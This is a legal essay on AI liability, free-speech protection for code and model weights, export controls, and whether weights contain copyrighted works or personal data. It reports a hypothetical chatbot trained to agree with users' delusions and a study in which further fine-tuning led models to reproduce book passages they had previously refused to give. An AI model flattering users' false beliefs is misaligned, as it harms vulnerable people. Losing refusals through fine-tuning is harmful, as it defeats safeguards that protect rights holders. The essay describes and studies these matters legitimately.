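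A useful test is whether the plaintiff can describe both the defect and its remedy without objecting to an idea. A complaint about an age check easily passes. A chatbot's claim to be a real person is a statement, but a false one about the product. It could count as a defect even under *Krone* because it concerns how the maker presents the product, not an unrelated subject like the horseradish in that case.

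Training is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and the chatbot learns to agree with a user's delusions. The choice of ratings is a design decision, but it affects only what the chatbot says, and correcting it means changing what the chatbot says. The distinction between design and content therefore does not settle the case, and a judge would have to decide whether a reply that no person wrote, and that the company's training made more likely, deserves the protection Sneed gave to authors.

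### The social media verdict and the suits that followed

Lawsuits over social media tested the same distinction. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling many of these cases in federal court, asked whether each feature of the apps resembled a physical product or an idea. She let claims about parental controls and age checks go ahead as product claims. In parallel cases in California state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability that year but allowed negligence claims.

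In March 2026, in one of the California cases, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict supports the view that jurors can judge design separately from content. It did not decide whether an app is a product, because Kuhl's ruling had removed that issue from the case. It is also an imperfect guide to chatbot cases, since most of what people see on social media comes from other users, while a chatbot's developer supplies the system that produces the words.

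Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, points to its protections for younger users. A court could decide whether the company misled the public about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

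Congress could settle that question nationwide. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Congress has not passed the bill and has until January 2027 to do so. The act would bring American law closer to Europe's on what counts as a product, but judges would still have to decide what makes a chatbot's design defective.

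### The three example systems under both regimes

The heartbeat detector is the easiest of the three to classify. It is a product in Europe and the United States, and its purpose is to prevent harm. If its network runs on the maker's server, the European rules treat that service as a component of the monitor. A breach of medical device law, or later of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, could create a presumption of defect. In the United States, federal law blocks most state claims about the design of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, but generally not claims about a device that the FDA cleared because it resembled an existing one.

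The same model weights in a training wristband could lead to a different result, because people are not entitled to expect a fitness gadget to find heart disease unless the maker's advertising suggests that it does. The insurer's customers would have little use for product liability in either system, because a higher premium is a purely financial loss. They would have to rely on insurance, discrimination or data protection law.

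The music recommender is also a product in Europe, but a dull playlist does not make it unsafe. However, if a faulty update deleted a user's home recordings and no backup existed, the user could claim any material loss, such as the cost of restoring them. In the United States, a judge would probably regard a bad recommendation as an idea rather than a product. A claim for the lost recordings would be more likely to succeed there under contract law, if the terms of service allowed it.

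The companion chatbot is a product in Europe even if it is free, as long as a company supplies it commercially. If it persuades a user to stop taking necessary medicine, the company could cite *Krone* and argue that the advice is information about medicine and the app is only the medium. The user could answer that the chatbot's purpose is to give replies, so dangerous replies are a characteristic of the product in a way that a health column is not a characteristic of a newspaper. The user's argument seems stronger, since software causes most of its harm through its outputs, and excluding information would otherwise cancel much of the new rule. No court has yet decided this under the directive. If the harm is psychological, a doctor would also have to recognise it as an injury, so ordinary loneliness or heartbreak would not be enough.

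An American plaintiff would do better to follow Garcia and base the claim on the chatbot's design, for example its failure to direct questions about medication to a doctor. The strength of that claim would vary by state.

If the chatbot's company licensed its model from another developer, both could be liable in Europe. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that product's maker gave. The chatbot's company might therefore be solely liable if its system prompt told the chatbot never to disagree with the user. If the model gives the same dangerous advice without that prompt, the developer would find the defence much harder to use.

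## Deciding whether code and model weights are protected as speech

A government may want to stop a company from publishing a dangerous program or sending it abroad, rather than leave the company to pay for harm afterwards. In the United States, the First Amendment limits this power because it bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Whether a restriction on code or weights is lawful can therefore depend on whether they count as speech.

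### Levels of scrutiny

Judges first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the government can still restrict the activity, but it needs a stronger justification. How strong the justification must be depends mainly on whether the restriction targets what people say.

| Level of scrutiny | When judges apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational basis** | The rule does not restrict speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim |
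| **Intermediate** | The rule restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than that interest requires |
| **Strict** | The rule restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Nearly every rule passes the first test, and few pass the last.

A licence requirement for speech also lets an official silence someone just by not answering. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a court. Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, but set no deadline for the decision. If weights are not speech, the rule would probably survive, since preventing epidemics is a legitimate aim. If they are speech,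 a judge could strike the rule down for the missing deadline alone, however dangerous the models were.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting it on the internet counted as exporting it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule because he wanted to publish an encryption program. Two of the three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) agreed with him.

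The majority's reasoning depended on the difference between source code, which a programmer writes and others can read, and object code, which a compiler makes from it for a machine to read. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. Judge Betty Fletcher compared this to mathematicians' use of equations, according to RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She also objected that officials could delay a licence indefinitely and had no clear criteria for granting one. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

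*Bernstein* is not binding precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It thought a program's function should matter only later, when a judge weighs the government's reasons for regulating the program. The court sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether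 the export rules would pass.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a restriction on posting a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley's website had posted the program in both source and object code. The court accepted that either kind of code can be speech when one programmer passes it to another. But it applied only intermediate scrutiny, because Congress had restricted the program for what it made a computer do, not for any information it gave programmers.

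After *Corley*, a publisher could usually persuade a judge that code was speech, but there was still a good chance that the court would uphold a rule aimed at the code's function.

### Printable guns and the order of the questions

The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) made the first part harder. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The company argued that all computer code is speech.

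In February 2026, Judge Cheryl Krause held for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She noted that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of a kick very well, but nobody has a free speech right to do it. She also likened code to flight charts, citing the mushroom guide case.

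Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. The court did not decide that gun files fail this test. Defense Distributed had not explained what its various files were or did, and had turned down a chance to add those details.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that the circuits disagree about when to consider function, with the Sixth Circuit doing so after deciding that the First Amendment applies and the Third Circuit doing so before. The Court directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but this does not mean that it will hear the case.

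The order affects who has to prove what. Under *Junger*, the government must justify its rule as soon as someone shows that it restricts source code. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that people use the code to express something, which is fairly easy for readable source code and harder for a weights file. Suppose a researcher publishes the heartbeat detector's training program with an article on how it penalises missed beats. Other researchers can read the program and criticise the method, so the program should count as speech in either court.

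### Are weights speech?

Weights look more like object code than source code, because machines use them and nobody wrote them. A person reading out the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B at one per second would need more than 250 years, and no single weight means anything by itself. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions and so are not speech in the way source code is.

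A file that nobody can read may still be speech. A digital photograph, like a weights file, is a long list of numbers, and the First Amendment covers it because people look at the picture. The analogy is limited because loading a weights file produces a machine that responds to whatever someone gives it, not a picture or any other fixed message.

A better argument for protection is that researchers share weights so that others can study, test and build on them. Rozenshtein was responding to a public comment, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Weights are also becoming easier to study. Willison reported in November 2026 that a language model running on a laptop could interpret them. *Corley* also supports this argument, because it covered object code that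 one programmer gave another.

Another article in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as pure speech, so restrictions on them would need to pass strict scrutiny. That seems too broad. A language model learns from human writing, but it can also produce working malware, and a rule aimed at the malware doesn't target anyone's opinions.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, describing general AI systems as tools that people use to express themselves or to do other things, such as designing proteins. Tools for expression get some protection; in 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But this protection is weaker than the protection for speech itself, and it would be weaker still for the heartbeat detector, which nobody uses for expression.

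Under the Third Circuit's test, the same weights file could be speech in one setting and not in another. If the detector's maker sends the file to a hospital's server, it is giving a machine something to run, and the First Amendment probably does not apply. If a university posts the file so that other researchers can find out which features of a heartbeat the network relies on, the university has a much better claim to First Amendment protection.

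Even then, a rule aimed at what a model can do would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, which a law can survive. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on American users. A ban on publishing models that express certain political views would be different, because it would target content.

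Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible because the protections are easy to include. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to the licence requirement because it allowed open-ended delay and had vague criteria, not because they thought encryption was harmless. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by setting a deadline, stating the grounds for refusal and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

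### Outputs and the right to receive them

A chatbot's replies look more like speech than its weights do, because people read them. But speech normally has a speaker, and no person writes the replies. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that there is no protected speech without a protected speaker. He would still give the replies the kind of weaker protection that the law gives to listening and to tools such as loudspeakers.

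One of Barthold's two arguments for full protection in *AI + 1A* (2026) is that Americans have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever it comes from. The Supreme Court relied on this right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, not the foreign publishers'. By the same reasoning, a user can have a right to read a chatbot's reply even though the chatbot has no rights.

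Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails, much as social media companies do when they decide which posts to show. The Supreme Court protected the companies' choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but it left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove. The music recommender raises a similar doubt, because it finds the tracks closest to the last one, whereas a human editor who picks songs is expressing a taste. The recommender's developers would do better to rely on the listener's right to hear the music.

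That right does not extend to everything a machine produces. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment, and the court held that the signals were not speech when customers used them that way. A heartbeat alarm that sends a nurse running to a bed resembles those signals, as does malware that a chatbot writes and another program runs immediately. A chatbot's comments on an election differ because the user has to think about them.

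Some people want to protect almost any use of a language model as speech. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the lawyer Preston Byrne's argument that the user is both speaker and listener, because the model only continues a text that the user's prompts have shaped. Mowshowitz doubts that courts would accept this, and predicts that if they did, the government would stop companies from training or releasing powerful models. Strong legal protection for outputs might therefore lead to tighter rules on weights.

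No American appeals court has settled the question, and the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death left it open. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) argues that many chatbot outputs are protected.

The answer matters most for companion chatbots, because several lawmakers want to keep them away from children. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Barthold argues that such bans restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors, supports him. A state would have a better chance of defending rules that do not depend on what the chatbot says, such as a limit on the length of a child's session.

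A rule can also raise free speech questions by making a company speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses laws that require developers to disclose information, such as details of their training data, with California as an early test case. A developer can challenge such a law even if weights and outputs are not speech, because the developer's own statements are speech.

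### Export control of weights

*Bernstein* and *Junger* were both about the Export Administration Regulations, which now apply to AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, counting the additions and multiplications used in training. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

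6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 140 times below the threshold, and the heartbeat detector would be far lower still.

The rule did not apply to published weights, however much computing went into them. A company could therefore have posted a model for anyone to download, but for many countries it would have needed a licence to send a customer a private copy. This exemption was odd as a security measure, but it spared BIS a challenge like Bernstein's, because nobody needed permission to publish.

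On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the special classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The new rule instead controls chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which would probably include the music recommender.

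No export classification now applies specifically to weights. Unpublished weights are still subject to the regulations, but in most cases an exporter needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and certain military uses. BIS can also require an individual company to get a licence by writing to it.

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. The government lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).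 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, had sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. No judge therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The order was open to challenge even without the First Amendment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights is probably an export, but doubts that answering a prompt is, because the user never sees the weights and BIS had itself said that potential access to technology does not "release" it. The government could answer that a rival can collect enough replies to train a similar model, a process called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, with difficulty, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States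 as an export.

### "Technology", "software" and "published"

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and "software" as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out. Both definitions fit the abstract framing. The 2025 rule listed weights under code 4E091, where the E stands for technology (software codes have a D). BIS therefore classed weights as information, while the UK Supreme Court later classed them as part of a program.

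How the government describes model weights in a free speech case could affect its position in export cases. Giving technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California counts as an export to the engineer's home country, but giving them object code does not. The government's best argument in a free speech case is that weights are only instructions for a machine. A company in an export case could use that argument to say that weights are object code, which it may share with foreign staff in the United States. The government can reply that a word may mean different things in different laws, but it would need to explain why weights are information in one case and not in the other.

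"Published" is the most abstract of the three terms. Software or technology is generally no longer subject to the regulations once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely, even though posting a weights file does not change what the model can do. The Harvard Law Review essay connects this exclusion to First Amendment values and suggests that Anthropic might have relied on it. That seems doubtful for the weights, because Anthropic had let people use the models but not download them.

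The regulations depart from this approach for a few dangerous files. A gun file that is ready for a 3D printer stays under export control even after someone posts it online, because the printer can make gun parts from it. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of models that can help design biological weapons. But Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. To be effective, the exception would have to require a licence before publication, which is the kind of rule that Bernstein challenged.

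## Deciding whether a model contains copyrighted works or personal data

A company that publishes or exports a model may also be distributing copyrighted works or personal data. If the weights contain a song, every copy of the weights file is also a copy of the song, and the songwriter can object to anyone storing or importing the file. If they contain facts about a patient, anyone who holds the file has duties towards that patient. If they contain neither, people can still object to how the developer trained the model or what it produces, but not to the file itself.

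### How a network memorises a text

A language model's weights file holds only numbers, so searching it for a novel's first line finds nothing, but the novel may still be recoverable from the model. During training, the model receives the words "It is a truth universally", and the training program adjusts the weights to make "acknowledged" a more likely next word. Jane Austen's sentence appears on many web pages, so the program repeats much the same adjustment until the model continues the sentence correctly almost every time. Many weights together make "acknowledged" the likely continuation, and no single weight stores the word.

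Engineers call this memorisation. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a model as having memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to produce the copy, and regurgitation is when the model produces it whether or not the user wanted it. On this definition, memorisation happens during training, and a prompt only reveals it.

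Researchers can measure how easily a passage comes out. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will produce the passage about 61 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about 0.5 percent of the time, and at 0.5 per token, practically never.

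Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this method on models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in steps, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. The figure for an earlier Meta model of similar size was 4.4 percent. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13 percent. Whether a model contains a book therefore has to be decided separately for each model and each book.

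Developers often argue that a model is far too small to contain its training data, which is true of the data as a whole but doesn't show whether the model contains a particular novel. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Meta trained it on roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. But a novel takes up less than half a megabyte, so the file has room for a few hundred thousand of them.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

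Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the English High Court. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining claim was about importing the finished model. British law forbids people from importing or dealing in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

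In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so Stability AI could not win merely by describing its model as abstract. It won because the judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty pointed out that an article can be an infringing copy even if it no longer holds a copy. According to Mondaq, the judge replied that the weights had never held one.

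As the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains, Getty did not argue that the weights included a reproduction of any of its photographs. It argued that it didn't need to, because making the weights had involved copying the photographs.

### GEMA v. OpenAI, and GEMA v. Suno

A week later, on 11 November, the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine German authors word for word in answer to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that containing them in this form was itself a reproduction. EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it is hard to argue that lyrics stored as probabilities are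 exempt.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence concerned only outputs, and that the court assumed what they revealed about the weights. The objection matters less for long passages. If a chatbot returns a whole verse when asked for the song, and did not look the song up online, the weights are the only plausible source.

On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber decided a harder case, GEMA's lawsuit against the music-generation company Suno. According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and had to repeat each prompt between 4 and 176 times to get recognisable versions of their melodies. Suno's training process had rounded away the fine detail of the recordings, so the model did not contain the recordings themselves.

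The court still found that the model contained the songs. The lyrics determine where the stresses fall but not the tune, so the tune must have come from the weights. The probability of a particular answer stays the same each time a prompt is repeated, so one matching output per song was enough. The court compared the weights to a type of JPEG whose information is scattered through the file, and the loss of detail to that in an MP3, which leaves out what listeners would not hear.

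### Whether the facts or the framing made the difference

The facts explain most of the difference between the two rulings. GEMA presented outputs that matched its song lyrics, while Getty did not allege that the weights contained its photographs. If GEMA had argued only that OpenAI trained on the lyrics, the Munich court's reasoning would have given it no claim over the model. Smith would have had to decide whether Stable Diffusion's weights stored Getty's photographs if Getty had shown that ordinary prompts reproduced them.

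Getty might have found that hard to show, because Stable Diffusion rarely memorises images. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared many times in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Among the 175 million pictures they found 109 near-copies. A claimant would need to find one of its own works among the few images the model has memorised.

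How a court describes the weights still affects how much evidence is enough. Smith described them by their origin, as patterns learned from pictures, while the Munich court described them by what people can get out of them. Under the Munich court's description, a model can contain a song, but someone then has to decide how easily the song must come out, for example whether one successful try in 176 is enough.

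The Munich court found that Suno's model contained the songs for the purposes of GEMA's reproduction claim, because the law on reproduction does not require that a work can be played back reliably. But it rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song cannot get it when they choose.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will take a stricter, functional approach, on which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. American law requires a copy to be fixed for "more than transitory duration", and their July draft concludes that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract probably fails this test, even though an engineer would say the model had memorised it. They find that result unsatisfying as policy.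 Lemley has defended AI companies in court, but Cooper and Grimmelmann had argued that a memorising model is a copy, so the prediction is not simply the industry's position. American courts have not yet ruled on the point.

The functional test has the odd consequence that a popular chatbot could distribute a work that is not straightforward for any one user to extract. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, a single user will probably never see the passage, but if a thousand people try once each, the chance that at least one of them gets it is over 99 percent.

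### The appeals and the European Court of Justice

None of these rulings is final. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and in September 2026 the case was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Suno can also appeal.

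The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for the EU, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of the publisher's news articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training and the trained model anyway, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The judges had not ruled by late November (Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case).

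One exception lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks this exception normally covers training. The Munich court accepts this in principle but holds that the exception no longer applies when training goes beyond analysis and reproduces the work itself in the weights. Few developers today could guarantee that their models won't memorise works, but the court added in *Suno* that developers who cannot prevent memorisation cannot use the exception for training on protected works at all.

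### Personal data in weights

Data protection authorities debated this question before copyright courts did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that a language model stores no such information. Training breaks a name into fragments and turns them into numbers that represent how fragments relate to one another. The paper argued that these numbers do not single anyone out, and that attacks that recover training data are too laborious to change this.

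The Hamburg thesis covers the model, not the system around it. A chatbot's inputs and outputs can still be personal data, so someone whose address appears in a reply can complain about the reply but cannot demand that the developer correct or erase the weights. According to the paper, unlawful training also does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can put a name back together with the facts about the person, and that differs from model to model. Storing the name in fragments does not rule this out, because an ordinary text file also breaks a name into letters and turns the letters into numbers, and it can still contain personal data.

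The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) took that approach five months later in *Opinion 28/2024*. The board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises developers to document these likelihoods, so extraction tests become part of a company's legal file.

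This standard is harder to meet than the one in copyright. A songwriter's claim requires a recognisable part of the song, while a single fact in any wording can be personal data. For example, a chatbot that correctly gives a politician's date of birth discloses information about a person without reproducing anyone's text. Supporters of Hamburg's view could reply that a model may produce a true fact by inference or luck. That is a fair point about one answer, but it is much weaker if the model gives the right date every time and gives equally precise dates for thousands of other people.

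### Injunctions, import, deletion and retraining

| | If the weights contain the work or data | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Injunction** | A court can forbid storing the weights as well as producing the outputs | A court can forbid only the outputs or further training |
| **Import** | Bringing the weights file into Britain can infringe copyright | Bringing it in does not infringe |
| **Deletion** | A person's right to erasure can extend to the model | The right covers training sets, chat logs and replies |
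| **Retraining** | May be the only sure way to remove the material | Needed only if a regulator objects to how the developer trained the model |

Location limits the first two remedies. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI could comply with the storage part by running its models elsewhere, though it would still have to keep the lyrics out of replies to German users. If Getty wins its appeal, the import rule would affect people who download Stable Diffusion to a British computer. Taylor Wessing (2026) presumes that the rule would not affect the web version, whose users only send requests to servers abroad, which would give Stability AI a way to avoid the ruling.

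A filter is the easiest way to comply with an order about outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests combining filters with licences and retraining, since developers cannot easily remove a text from a trained model. A filter does not change the model's weights, and training a model to refuse can leave the memorized text in them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three models that refuse to reproduce long passages from books: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers trained them further on other books, then gave them plot summaries from 81 test books and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. After the extra training, the models reproduced word for word passages they had previously refused to give.

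The only certain way to remove a text from a model is to retrain the model without it. Meta reported using about seven million hours of chip time to train Llama 3.1 70B, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, and the largest models cost far more. American copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies but does not require it. Because retraining is so expensive, a judge would probably prefer damages where a single book is at stake.

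Data protection authorities have a wider choice of measures. According to the EDPB, they can fine a developer, restrict the processing (Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023) or order the deletion of unlawfully used data. They can also order the deletion of the model itself if this is proportionate and no lesser measure would be enough. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* also covers how unlawful training affects later use of the model, which depends on whether personal data remain in the weights. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of its use. If personal data remain, another company that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained them.

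The United States has required models to be deleted regardless of what they contained. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission found that the photo app Ever had misled users about face recognition, and the settlement required its maker to delete the models it had trained on their pictures, because those models came from unlawful conduct. Getty made a similar argument based on origin and lost, because British copyright law requires a copy. Origin is easier to prove than content, since the developer's records show what it trained on, but an order based on origin can destroy a model that contains no copyrighted works or personal data.

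### The three example systems

The heartbeat detector's developers train it on patients' recordings, which are health data. If the detector were the single neuron described earlier, its two weights and one bias could not store anyone's recording. A larger network might reveal something about the patients. Someone who already has a person's ECG could feed it in and check whether the network's outputs show unusually high confidence, which would suggest that the person was in the training set. The developers should test for this before calling the weights anonymous. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on who can identify the people concerned. A hospital that receives only the weights may therefore have fewer duties than a developer that also keeps the patient list.

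The music recommender's network is trained on songs but produces coordinates, so a listener cannot get a melody out of it. Under the Munich test, it would be hard to show that the network contains any song. If the recommender's database stores the recordings, however, those are ordinary copies that need a licence.

The companion chatbot raises both copyright and personal data problems. It may reproduce memorized song lyrics, as ChatGPT did with GEMA's. It also keeps notes about each user in a database outside the model, which the company can delete in seconds when the user asks. If the company has also retrained the model on users' conversations, the same request may extend to the weights, and the company will have to show that nobody can extract that user's personal data from them.

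## Choosing what a rule attaches to

People drafting new AI rules can avoid many of the questions that have occupied judges, such as whether a network is a program or whether weights contain a song. They can choose a trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply, that is easier to establish. Current laws and proposals mostly use one of four triggers: how much computation was used to train a model, what the model can do, what people use the system for, or how large the developer is.

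### A quantity of computation

For a given type of model, more training computation usually means more capability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls training computation relatively easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high computation threshold spares small developers. Developers also have to reserve chips in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold.

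The AI Act's rules for a model depend partly on how much computation was used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

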